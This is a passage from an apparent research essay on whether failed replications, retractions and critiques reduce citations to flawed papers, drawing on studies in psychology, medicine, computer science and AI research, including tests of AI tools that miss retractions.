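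Favourable citations may have fallen more than the total, since some later citations were critical. Clark and colleagues cite estimates of 3% to 12% for the share of citations that are critical. They did not classify citations themselves, so they could not measure how many authors still relied on the original claims.

### Larger studies from 2026

A larger data set may soon give a better answer. FORRT, a community that promotes open and reproducible research, has built FLoRA, a database of more than 2,100 pairs of original studies and replications. Weinerova and colleagues, who help run it, warn that it is neither complete nor representative, because researchers do not choose studies to replicate at random.

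In May 2026 Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler presented preliminary results from more than 1,000 replications in several fields, in *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* They estimate the effect of failed replications using matched control studies, which Clark and colleagues did not have. They also test whether the effect depends on factors such as the journal's rank or whether the paper is free to read. The conference abstract says that failed replications often do not appear to reduce the use of original claims, but it gives no estimate of the effect.

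FORRT's *FLoRA Citation Impact Explorer* covers the same questions on a website that updates weekly. It lines up the original studies by the year of their first replication and plots citations before and after that year. It also counts works that cite both an original and at least one of its replications, so it could eventually supply co-citation rates for many fields. Its counts come from OpenCitations, an open database of references.

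The team is also planning a randomized trial, described in *FLoRA-Notify* (Wallrich, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). It will notify randomly chosen preprint authors about replications of studies they cite. If these authors cite more replications than those who aren't notified, the difference can be attributed to the notice. None of the citation studies so far could establish cause.

### Medical claims contradicted by trials

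In medicine, a claim often comes from an observational study, which compares people who happened to take a treatment with people who did not. A randomised trial assigns the treatment by chance, so it is much better at separating the treatment's effect from other differences between the groups. A trial that contradicts an observational study can therefore be stronger evidence against the claim than a repeat of the original design, even though the trial is not an exact replication.

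According to Hardwicke and colleagues, a 2007 study by Athina Tatsioni and colleagues showed that favourable citations to observational studies can persist after randomised trials have strongly contradicted the claims. This suggests that doubts about how well replicators copied the original method do not fully explain the pattern in psychology. A doctor who cites the older study cannot easily dismiss a good trial for using a different design, since that design is the reason to trust the trial more.

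Many highly cited medical studies have no replication for later authors to cite. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (2024) identified 89 such studies that met its criteria, and only 24 had a suitable replication. When a paper cites one of the other 65 without a replication, there may have been none to cite.

Raff's analysis is more encouraging about medicine, because papers that replicated were cited more often than those that did not. But he compared citations over the first ten years after publication, and much of that period could have come before the replication. The result therefore does not show that anyone stopped citing a paper because it had failed to replicate. Researchers may have recognised the better studies without the replication, or the better studies may have been more useful for other reasons.

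### Reproducible papers in machine learning

Raff also examined machine learning, using papers whose results he had tried to reproduce himself. The papers he could reproduce had higher citation rates, as did papers whose authors had released their code and papers with more references per page. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) mentions another study that links replication and citations, but notes that very few researchers have studied incentives for rigour in the field.

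These results don't show how critiques affect citations, though they seem to contradict the AI cases, in which critiques often did little to slow citations to their targets. Nobody who cited the papers could have been responding to Raff's failures to reproduce them, because he had withheld the titles. He worried that readers would take "not reproducible by this author" to mean "not reproducible", and that this would distress junior researchers. When he later released citation data, he added a little noise to make the papers harder to identify.

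A simpler explanation is that people use methods they can get to work. A researcher who downloads the code and gets good results will probably cite the paper, while one who fails may try another method. Reproducible papers would then get more citations even without any published criticism, but this would help only with claims that users test for themselves. Someone who trains a sparse autoencoder can see that the code runs and that the features have plausible labels, but as the experiments on random networks showed, neither reveals whether the features reflect anything the model has learned.

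Raff's sample is also unusual because he chose many of the papers out of personal interest. He tried to reproduce them on his own, so some of the failures may be due more to his limited time or expertise than to problems with the papers. The study is some evidence that citations in machine learning favour work that other people can repeat, but it includes no critiques, so it doesn't measure how often authors cite them.

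## Retracted papers that are still cited

After a failed replication, the original paper stays in the journal, and readers have to decide which result to believe. A retraction mostly settles the question, because the journal tells readers not to rely on the paper. If authors leave out critiques mainly because they see them as one side of an open dispute, citations to retracted papers should almost stop.

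### What a retraction does

A journal can correct part of a flawed paper, publish an expression of concern that warns readers about possible problems, or retract the paper. An expression of concern may later become a retraction if the evidence grows. Retraction is the strongest response because it withdraws the whole paper, as Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger explain in *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2015). Editors, the paper's authors or their employer can start a retraction. Journals retract only about one paper in ten thousand.

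The journal announces the retraction in a notice, which may give detailed reasons or be a single sentence long. The retracted paper usually stays online, with a watermark or the word "RETRACTED" before its title. Copies downloaded before the retraction have no such mark. *Propagation of Error* (Cor and Sood, 2022) cites an earlier study that found 1,340 retracted articles in personal libraries on Mendeley, a reference manager.

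A retraction does not always mean that the findings are wrong. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, sorted 1,104 biomedical retractions by whether other researchers could still build on the results:

| Do the findings still stand? | Retractions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (for example, the publisher printed the paper twice) | 202 | 18% |
| Uncertain, or only in part | 289 | 26% |
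| No | 589 | 53% |
| No notice found | 24 | 2% |

### Fewer citations, but few warnings

Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing Knowledge in the Scientific Community*, compared 677 retracted biomedical papers with control articles published just before and after each one. Yearly citations to the retracted papers fell by 65% relative to the controls, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), with a drop of 50% in the first year and 72% by the tenth. In a larger sample, Azoulay and colleagues found that citations to other papers on related topics fell by 6%, and they described the loss for retracted papers as about ten times that, or roughly 60%. Psychology papers seem to lose only about a tenth of their citations after a failed replication.

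Cor and Sood's results look much less encouraging. They collected 3,029 retracted articles from Web of Science, along with about 74,000 citations up to August 2016. At least 31% of the citations came a year or more after the retraction. Of the 256 later citing articles they read, 234 (91%) mentioned no problem with the retracted work, compared with 98% before the retractions. The notices therefore had only a small effect on how often citing authors warned readers.

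Both findings can be true. Suppose a paper and its matched control each get 20 citations a year. After three years, the journal retracts the paper and its citations fall by 65%, to 7 a year, while the control still gets 20.

| Period | Retracted paper | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before the retraction | 60 | 60 |
| First year after it | 7 | 20 |
| Next four years | 28 | 80 |
| Total | 95 | 160 |

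In the five years after the retraction, the paper gets 35 citations instead of 100. Of its 95 total citations, 28 (29%) still come a year or more after the retraction, and if 91% of those mention no problem, about 25 treat the paper as sound. That share also depends on when the journal retracts the paper. If it had done so after one year instead of three, 28 of 55 citations (51%) would have come a year or more later, even though the retraction had the same effect on yearly citations.

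The example also shows why the 91% figure understates the effect of retractions. Authors who know about a retraction mostly stop citing the paper, so those who still cite it mainly don't know or don't care. Citations without a warning fall by about two thirds, from nearly 20 a year to between 6 and 7. Critical letters caused no clear drop like this, although 10% to 15% of later citing papers mentioned them, close to the 9% that note a problem with a retracted paper.

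Cor and Sood found the same combination in their data. Retracted papers lost nearly 50% of their yearly citations relative to articles from the same journals, dates and fields. This may be lower than the earlier study's 65% because many of the retractions were recent, and the loss in the earlier study also began at 50% and then grew.

One of their cases shows both effects. In 2005, researchers reported that human stem cells could spontaneously turn cancerous in the laboratory. They retracted the paper in August 2010 because they could not repeat the result, which probably came from contaminated cell cultures. The paper had more than 375 citations by then, or about 70 a year, and gained more than 400 others by January 2022, or about 35 a year. The yearly rate halved, but more than half of the citations came after the retraction. In 2012, one group cited the paper as describing an obstacle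 to its own cancer treatment that may never have existed.

Another study had found no significant difference in citations between retracted papers and controls. In a comment on the blog post, Jeffrey Furman explained that the study had compared citation totals after the retraction, while his team had measured the change in each paper's citations. Retracted papers are often heavily cited at first. If one falls from 20 citations a year to 7 and its control gets 7 throughout, their totals after the retraction are equal, even though the retracted paper has lost 65% of its yearly citations.

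### How later authors describe retracted papers

A paper retracted for plagiarism may still be correct, so citing it without a warning does not always repeat a factual error. In a random sample of 100 retraction notices, Cor and Sood found that 39 gave plagiarism, including self-plagiarism, as a major reason. Major errors or fraud contributed to another 51. Many later citations are also only background. In a 2011 conference paper quoted under The Scholarly Kitchen's post, John Budd and colleagues reported that 78% of the citations they examined were in literature reviews or similar passages, while 16% made substantive use of the retracted work.

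Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, looked at what citing authors wrote. They chose the 15 retracted papers from one large publisher that had received more than ten citations between January 2015 and March 2016, and read 238 of the citing documents. A positive citation treated the paper as legitimate earlier work and used its findings as support. The results for five of the papers differed widely:

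| Subject of the retracted paper | Reason for retraction | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine and the heart | manipulated images | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Leadership | irregular data | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning skin cells into neurons | manipulated images and data | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Braided materials | authors had already published it | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Genetically modified maize | too few animals to draw conclusions | 6 | 7 | 9 |

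The maize study was the only one of the five with more negative citations than positive ones. It claimed that rats fed on modified maize developed more tumours, and both the claim and the retraction were widely covered in the news, so anyone working on the subject had probably heard of the dispute. The journal that published the leadership paper consulted three statistics experts and then issued a long, detailed retraction notice, but all 23 citing papers still used the paper's findings as support, apparently because their authors hadn't read the notice.

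Some of the other authors had better excuses for citing retracted papers. The braided materials paper duplicated an article in a hard-to-obtain Chinese journal, so people may have cited the version they could read. In the retraction notice for a paper on Alzheimer's disease, its authors said they still believed their conclusions.

Bar-Ilan and Halevi selected these 15 papers because they were still attracting citations, so they are not typical of retracted papers in general. The study shows how authors use retracted work when they cite it, but not how often they cite it.

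### Trials by one author

A 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland casts doubt on whether retractions always reduce citations. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*, the four examined 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher. They had reported concerns about all 172 to the journals in 2019. Journals had since retracted 23, issued expressions of concern about 38, attached some other notice to 41 and left 70 without a notice.

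Citations rose steadily for papers with and without notices, peaked between 45 and 65 months after publication, and then declined similarly for both groups. Studd and colleagues found little evidence that any kind of notice meaningfully affected citations.

One likely reason is delay. The retraction notices came five years after publication on average, close to when citations naturally peak, and the researchers suspect that by then the trials were too well established in databases and other papers for a notice to matter. In the earlier biomedical study, half of the retractions came within two years. But delay should not completely hide an effect, because a 65% fall would still have stood out against the slower decline of the other papers.

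The comparison with the unflagged papers may also understate the effect. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found that an author's earlier papers in other subfields lost about 10% of their citations after a retraction. If the retractions made people wary of all of this researcher's trials, the 70 papers without notices would have lost citations too. A loss of that size is probably too small to explain the whole result.

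Jodi Schneider, who directs a laboratory on information quality at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called the study valuable but was not convinced that it applies more widely. The researchers replied that the trials had appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers, and later wrote that people should treat the result as general until someone shows otherwise. The variety of journals makes it unlikely that one publisher's poor practice explains the result. But larger studies with matched controls had already found big falls in citations, so the burden of proof is on those who claim that retractions generally make no difference. The preprint covers only 23 retractions, so it is better evidence that some late retractions fail to reduce citations than that retractions generally do.

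### Retractions in computer science

Computer science is the field closest to AI with a large study of retractions. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (Shepperd and Yousefi, 2023) found 2,816 retracted computer science papers in a database dated May 2022. Shepperd and Yousefi counted citations to a sample of 120 by hand, using Google Scholar, and found that 76 had been cited at least once in a calendar year after the year of their retraction. One had 82 such citations.

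The sample had 1,472 citations, of which 672 (46%) came after the year of retraction. This is higher than Cor and Sood's 31%, but it doesn't show that computer scientists are more careless. Half of the field's retractions came within 68 days of publication, which left little time to cite those papers beforehand. The two studies also used different databases, and Shepperd and Yousefi had no controls, so they could not measure whether citations fell.

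Retracted papers are still cited partly because several versions of the same paper circulate. The typical paper in the sample had three versions online, and one had 18. Only 98 of the 120 papers were clearly marked as retracted in at least one version. A reader who finds a preprint or a copy on a university website may therefore see no warning, even if the publisher has added one to the official version.

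The errors can also spread to summaries of research. About 30% of the sampled papers were cited in at least one systematic review, which collects the studies on a question and weighs them together. Telling the citing authors about a retraction may not be enough to fix this. Shepperd and Yousefi describe an experiment involving 88 papers that had cited retracted work. Researchers emailed each paper's authors, but a year later only nine of the papers had a published notice about the problem.

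Publishers often retract computer science papers for reasons that have little to do with disputed results. The database lists fake peer review as a reason for 20% of these retractions, randomly generated text for 14%, and problems with results for only 3%. Publishers gave little or no explanation for 56%, compared with 26% in other fields. Most of the retracted papers were conference papers, and publishers retracted many of them in bulk. The leading machine learning conferences, where much alignment research appears, have no comparable process for retracting papers.

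The nonsense papers did attract few citations. The sample included 16 of them, with only nine citations between them.

### AI tools that repeat retracted findings

Researchers also use chatbots to find and summarise papers, and chatbots can repeat retracted findings without a warning. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) chose 217 well-known papers that journals had retracted or critics had seriously questioned. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

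The prompt had not asked about retractions, so the model might have identified some of them if asked. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) therefore asked three other models about retractions directly. The models had no internet access, but journals had retracted all 161 papers early enough for the news to appear in their training data. The best model recognised 18% of the retractions and the worst 12%. All three were wrong about 125 of the papers. When a model recognised a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason.

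False alarms were very rare in that test but not in all others. In October 2025, Konradin Metze and colleagues reported on 21 chatbots given a reference list that included 50 retracted papers by one researcher. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of the same researcher's sound papers, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other people with the same surname and initial. They seem to have flagged some papers because of the author's reputation instead of checking each one.

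In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI literature-search tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers, including the ten most-cited retracted papers. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. A tool passed only if all five answers were correct.

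| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers included in overviews or lists without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The bottom three products, all designed for researchers, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect these tools rely on databases that are not updated often enough. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying it was retracted counted as wrong. The right-hand column is also hard to interpret, because a tool could avoid the error by not finding the paper.

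All of these models are more than a year old, and there appears to be no published test of the newest ones. Current models may do much better if they look up each paper online. The older results show that models cannot reliably identify retracted papers from training alone.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that the damage could grow when AI systems carry out research themselves. A search for a hypothesis tends to return papers that support it, the model then turns mixed evidence into a neat account, and an automated reviewer scores the account higher for sounding confident. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together would amplify the original bias about 2.18 times. The mechanism is plausible, but the multipliers are rough assumptions based on related studies, and nobody has measured them in a working system.

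### Why alignment papers are different

Retracted papers are an imperfect guide to challenged alignment papers, which are usually honest and often partly right. Of the 589 biomedical retractions with invalid findings, only 31% were clearly due to honest mistakes, or about one in six of all the retractions in the study. The paper on contrast-consistent search would fit better among the 289 retracted papers whose findings were uncertain or only partly invalid, since its main argument is wrong but its accuracy figures are still valid.

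People seem to react to scandal as well as to error. Azoulay and colleagues found that a retraction reduced citations to other researchers' papers on related topics, and did so more after fraud or misconduct than after an honest mistake. Academics reacted much more strongly than scientists in industry, which suggests that some were protecting their reputations. Part of the 65% fall in citations to retracted papers may also be a reaction to scandal, which an honest alignment paper would not provoke.

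A large fall in citations would not be desirable in alignment research, where a challenged paper's method or data may remain useful. It matters more whether citing authors warn readers about the challenge than whether they stop citing the paper.

Unlike a retracted paper, a critiqued paper carries no official mark that leads readers or AI tools to the problem, so they have to find the critique themselves. But a critique may offer a method that other researchers can reuse, as Carlini and Wagner's did, which gives them more reason to cite it than a retraction notice. The share of later citations that acknowledge a problem could therefore be higher for critiqued papers than the 9% for retracted ones.

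## Why critiques are cited less, tested against the cases

Authors may leave out a critique because they have never heard of it, think it is wrong, or cite the claim for an unrelated reason. A critique may also get few citations even if every author cites responsibly. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but their effects differ. Some would raise the citation ratio without showing that anyone ignored a relevant objection. Others would lower the co-citation rate, because authors who cite the claim do not mention the critique.

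### The target's head start

If critiques get fewer citations only because they come later, the gap should close when both counts cover the same years. In fisheries research, counting citations per year reduced the ratio of citations of original papers to citations of their critiques from about 32:1 to 17:1, which is still large.

The fact that critiques are newer than their targets doesn't explain most of the other cases well. Grad-CAM gained 9.6 times as many citations as the best-known critique of saliency maps over the same three years. Comments in the *American Economic Review* received about a tenth as many citations per year as the original papers over the same period. Nakkiran's reply on adversarial examples came out only three months after its target but reportedly has 2% as many citations. Carlini and Wagner's critique of defensive distillation came out after its target and still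 overtook it in citations.

A head start could still matter if early citations bring in readers who then cite the paper themselves. Between about 2020 and 2023, Grad-CAM's citation count grew by a factor of 5.3 and the critique's by a factor of 5.4, while Grad-CAM's lead widened from about 2,200 citations to about 11,700. This pattern would appear if papers attracted citations in proportion to those they already had, but also if Grad-CAM were useful to more people.

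### Critics choose famous papers

If critics choose targets that are already popular, a high ratio partly reflects that choice. Suppose a typical paper in a field gets 20 citations, and critics pick a paper with 400. If their critique gets 40, the ratio is 10, even though the critique got twice as many citations as a typical paper.

The journal data support this, since the papers criticised in letters were more popular than average before the letters appeared. Critics may also avoid obscure targets out of kindness. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) takes its examples from highly successful academics to avoid harming people early in their careers. Schaeffer and colleagues want machine learning conferences to judge critiques partly by the influence of the work they criticise. This would be a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it would also keep citation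 ratios high.

A target's fame cannot explain a low co-citation rate. In the example, anyone who cited the target after the critique appeared could also have cited the critique. The AI cases don't test whether fame explains why critiques are cited less, because all their targets were prominent. Testing that would require critiques of little-known papers for comparison.

### Citing a paper for something else

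The fisheries study showed that authors who cite a paper for its method, data or place in history often have no reason to mention a dispute over one of its results.

Doc2Vec is a good AI example because the method and the disputed result are easy to separate. *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (2014), by Quoc Le and Tomas Mikolov, introduced the method, which trains a model to represent a document as a list of numbers by predicting its words. The paper reported an error rate of 7.42% in judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, 1.3 percentage points lower than the previous best.

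Mikolov and other colleagues could not confirm that figure in *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues, 2014). Their own version reached only 88.73% accuracy. On Le's advice they changed a training setting and got 92.6%, which matches the original, but only if they did not shuffle the training and test data, so they considered the result invalid. The order of the reviews probably gave away information about the answers, though they did not say so.

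The method itself fared better. *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec with Practical Insights into Document Embedding Generation* (2016) reports that doc2vec performs robustly when trained on large outside collections of text. This gives researchers good reason to cite the 2014 paper for its method, but not to cite the 7.42% figure as a record. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the paper's nearly 14,000 citations rely on that figure.

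*On the shoulders of fallen giants* (Woo and Walsh, 2024), a study of citation behaviour, lists Le and Mikolov's paper among ways to turn text into numbers without mentioning the dispute. Woo and Walsh used a different method in their analysis, so the dispute did not affect their results.

This explanation works less well for papers that people cite mainly for a finding. After the large replication of ego depletion failed, most citations to the 1998 study were still favourable. Woo and Walsh also looked at 20 random passages citing papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier for reasons such as fabricated data. None mentioned the retraction, and most seemed to base their own argument on the retracted paper.

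### Not knowing about the critique

If authors omit critiques mainly because they don't know about them, authors working further from the topic should omit them more often, and publicizing critiques should lead more authors to cite them. Papers closer to the topic are somewhat more likely to cite critical letters. Woo and Walsh looked for a similar pattern in 103,245 citations to 2,123 retracted papers. Of those citations, 38% came after the year of retraction.

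They distinguished two ways of missing a retraction. An engaged author reads the paper but doesn't see the notice. A heuristic author relies on cues such as the journal's reputation or other papers' reference lists, perhaps without reading the paper. Earlier estimates of how often authors cite papers they haven't read vary widely. In one survey, authors had thoroughly read about three quarters of the works they cited. Another study tracked misprints that spread between reference lists and estimated that authors had copied 70% to 90% of citations from other papers.

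Woo and Walsh used journal prestige to distinguish careful authors who miss a retraction from authors who trust a famous journal's name. Retractions in famous journals get more attention, so careful authors should be less likely to miss them, even in a distant field. Authors who trust the name should be more likely to cite a retracted paper from a famous journal. The researchers used a language model to measure how far each citing article's topic was from the retracted paper's, then compared citations to the same paper, adjusting for its age and the year of each citation.

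| Where the retracted paper appeared | Increase in the chance that a citation came after the retraction, for each standard deviation of distance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary journal | 0.8 percentage points |
| Journal with a high impact factor | 1.9 percentage points |

This fits the idea that authors use a journal's name as a shortcut in unfamiliar fields. But both effects are small next to the 38% average, and the difference between the two kinds of journal was not statistically significant on one of the three measures of distance. Another possible explanation is that specialists hear about retractions in famous journals sooner and stop citing those papers, which would leave a larger share of distant citations even if nobody relied on the journal's name. Specialists would still know more than outsiders, but the result would be weaker evidence that outsiders cite papers without reading them.

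Explicit warnings were rare. Woo and Walsh found a form of the word "retract" in only 83 of 4,777 passages that cited a paper after its retraction (1.7%). In biomedicine, *Continued use of retracted papers* reports 722 of 13,252 (5.4%).

The retracted paper that linked vaccines to autism is an exception. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* shows that 38% of the works citing it between 2005 and 2010 documented its partial retraction. After the full retraction in 2010, the share documenting either retraction rose to 72% for 2011 to 2018, and in 2018 it was 54 of 61 works. Publicity probably helped, but many authors must have cited the paper because of the scandal, which gave them an unusual reason to mention the retraction. The researchers also accepted a warning anywhere in the citing work, including its reference list, so their figures are higher than counts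 based on single passages.

Not knowing about critiques can't be the whole reason people don't cite them, since economists criticised in the *American Economic Review* usually didn't cite the comments on their work, which they almost certainly knew about. In the hand checks of AI papers, specialists often cited the critiques, but the checks included too few outsiders to show whether they are less aware of them.

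### Knowing about the critique and rejecting it

An author who rejects a critique and explains why has to cite it, which raises the co-citation rate. Authors who reject it silently and cite only the original claim lower the rate, and a citation count cannot distinguish them from authors who did not know about the critique. In the psychology cases, about half of the articles that cited a failed replication but still favoured the finding gave an argument for doing so. The data do not show how many other authors had read the replication and cited only the original.

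Experiments can at least show what persuades people to accept a critique. In *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (2013), Eriksson and Simpson asked American users of Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to imagine a published finding and a later report that contradicted it. Participants rated how likely the original finding was to be valid, from 0% to 100%. The table gives the average ratings from two of their experiments.

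| Backing for the contrary report | First experiment (96 people) | Second experiment (182 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None from the original journal or authors | 78.9 | 58.6 |
| The same journal published it | 50.3 | 41.3 |
| The original authors accepted it | 41.6 | 20.8 |
| Both | 16.4 | 13.9 |

In the second experiment, the original authors' acceptance lowered belief by about 38 points, and publication in the same journal lowered it by about 17. This experiment dropped the first one's descriptions of the journals as prestigious or low-ranked, but participants who read that the report was in a different journal also learned that the original journal's editor had rejected it. The rejection is a reason to doubt the report, so the 17 points do not measure the effect of the journal's name alone. Each participant also rated all four situations, which made it easier to guess what the researchers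 were testing.

A third experiment avoided some of these problems. It used a real study of Americans' views on wealth inequality, and its 73 participants all had at least a master's degree in a social science. Each was told of only one place of publication for the critique. Belief in the original study fell by 20.9 points if the critique was in the same journal and by 8.7 if it was in a lower-ranked one. Belief fell further in both groups after participants read details of both studies, by 10.9 and 14.2 points respectively, with no significant difference between the groups. But the critique was Eriksson and Simpson's own, and the original authors disputed it in print, so lower belief was not necessarily more accurate.

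These experiments measured belief, which seems only weakly linked to citations in AI. Burns agreed with most of Roger's criticism of CCS, and the original team agreed with Nakkiran's main conclusion about adversarial examples. Eriksson and Simpson's results suggest that this agreement should have persuaded many readers. Yet Nakkiran's reply has few citations compared with the paper it challenges, perhaps because the original team's revised paper already includes his qualification. When the original authors agree with a correction, they may help it spread but reduce citations to the person who made it.

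### A critique that is hard to find or cite

Critiques in footnotes, forums and shared reports should get fewer citations than those with their own paper and a clear title. The psychology replications fit this prediction. The facial feedback replication had its own report and reached a much higher co-citation rate than the report shared by about 100 experiments. The two also differed in fame and strength of evidence, so the form of publication may explain only part of the difference.

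One of the doubts about Doc2Vec, which Schaeffer and colleagues describe as scattered across the internet, was in a citable paper by the end of 2014. It was easy to miss because Mesnil and colleagues called the result invalid in a footnote, and their paper's title and abstract are about combining several methods of classifying reviews.

Later papers repeated the doubt without making it much easier to find. *Neural Information Retrieval* (2016), a literature review, reports that Mikolov's later work had "disavowed" the finding, and that researchers still often used the method as a baseline. *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec* mentions the failed attempts and refers readers to a forum thread. In 2022, Raff and Farris mentioned the problem in one sentence and linked to the same thread. None of these papers is mainly about the disputed result, so their citation counts can't show how far the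 criticism has spread.

A critique that is easy to find may still get few citations. The economics comments appeared in the same journal as their targets, yet most authors who cited the originals did not cite the comments. Critiques published on the web can also be cited, as Google DeepMind's web post criticising SAEs has been in later papers.

### What is particular to machine learning conferences

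The largest machine learning conferences have no editorial boards that can retract papers and no way to attach a correction after publication, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. The conferences also don't formally link a paper to its critique, so someone who opens the original sees no sign of the dispute.

The nearest equivalent is at ICLR, which allows public comments on papers under review. Schaeffer and colleagues think these comments get little attention and carry little weight. One of them argued in such a comment that a 2025 submission had suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair, who oversees the reviewers, rejected the paper, but others overruled the decision and the conference gave the paper a prominent slot. This is one side's account of a dispute, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes because better evidence is scarce.

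In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right to revoke a paper's publication status if the authors break its code of ethics or if nobody presents the work, but neither rule covers an honest mistake. *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (NeurIPS, 2024) lists sanctions that mostly target people, such as suspension from future conferences. The list does not include retraction, although it is not exhaustive.

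Schaeffer and colleagues propose a separate conference track for refutations and critiques, with a link between each critique and its target. NeurIPS has since taken a step in this direction. According to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is an official track of the 2026 conference, as an experiment. The track has accepted 16 papers for presentation in Sydney in December 2026.

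The new track leaves much of the problem unsolved. Its papers belong to the proceedings of a separate journal, and the call includes no plan to link to them from the papers they test. The track also covers only claims published since 2025, which excludes the original papers on CCS, saliency maps, SAEs and adversarial examples, although researchers still use them.

The opposing view, which has good evidence behind it, is that strong critiques already reach the main conferences and so don't need a special track. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves mention an award-winning 2021 paper that found many reported advances in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, were not improvements. NeurIPS accepted the best-known critique of saliency maps, and ICML accepted the critique of nine defences against adversarial examples and two of the main critiques of SAEs.

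Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critiques have a harder time in peer review, because many reviewers don't care about the work being criticized and a few have ties to it. The first conference to review Carlini and Wagner's paper did reject it. But good papers of every kind get rejected, and neither side gives acceptance rates for critiques and for other papers of similar quality.

The AI cases suggest that a thorough critique with new experiments can get into a leading conference. Smaller corrections have more trouble, because a bug, a badly tuned baseline or a result that depends on unshuffled data may take only two pages to explain, which suits a journal comment but not a typical conference paper. Neither kind of critique is linked from the paper it challenges, so even an accepted one does not appear beside that paper.

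### A critique that offers nothing to build on

Researchers cite what they use, so critiques that supply a test, an attack or a dataset should get more citations than those that only show a claim is wrong. The best-cited critiques of defensive distillation and saliency maps fit this prediction, though they may have had other advantages.

The same problem discourages people from writing critiques. *MLRC 2026* (2026), from the organisers of NeurIPS's reproducibility track, explains that reproducibility studies are hard to reward because they propose no new model design, set no record and introduce no dataset.

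Targets often have an extra advantage because they come with code. Raff and Farris report that releasing code brings short-term gains in citations and adoption, but argue that it can also hide errors. Without the code, they argue, people would have to rebuild a method from the paper, and would mostly use and cite it only if it worked. Their main example is word2vec, Doc2Vec's predecessor for single words. Its code was widely used, but six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the steps in the code differed from those in the paper. Raff and Farris admit that they lack good evidence for the general argument and don't know how to design an experiment to test it.

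Many authors who cite a reusable critique may never mention its target, as with the ego depletion replication. A critique that provides a useful tool can therefore lower the citation ratio while leaving the co-citation rate almost unchanged.

### The cases compared

In the table, "measured" means that counts or coded citations show the pattern the explanation predicts, though this does not prove that the explanation is correct. "Inferred" means that the explanation seems plausible given what the papers are and how people use them, but nobody has measured it in that case.

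| Explanation | Fits (measured) | Fits (inferred) | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start | Fisheries | SAEs | Saliency maps, economics comments, defensive distillation (all measured) |
| Famous targets | Journal letters | CCS, saliency maps, SAEs, Doc2Vec | Defensive distillation, where the critique overtook a famous target (measured) |
| Cited for something else | Fisheries | Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Doc2Vec | Ego depletion (measured) |
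| Not knowing | Journal letters and retracted papers, by distance of topic | Applied work with saliency maps | Economists citing their own criticised papers (measured) |
| Knowing and rejecting | Psychology replications, where authors cited both papers | Economists citing their own criticised papers | Adversarial examples as features, where the original authors agreed (inferred) |
| Hard to find or cite | Psychology replications, shared report against separate report | CCS forum posts, Doc2Vec, Nakkiran's reply | Economics comments (measured), web post on SAEs (inferred) |
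| Nothing to build on | Defensive distillation, saliency maps | Nakkiran's reply, Doc2Vec | No clear case |
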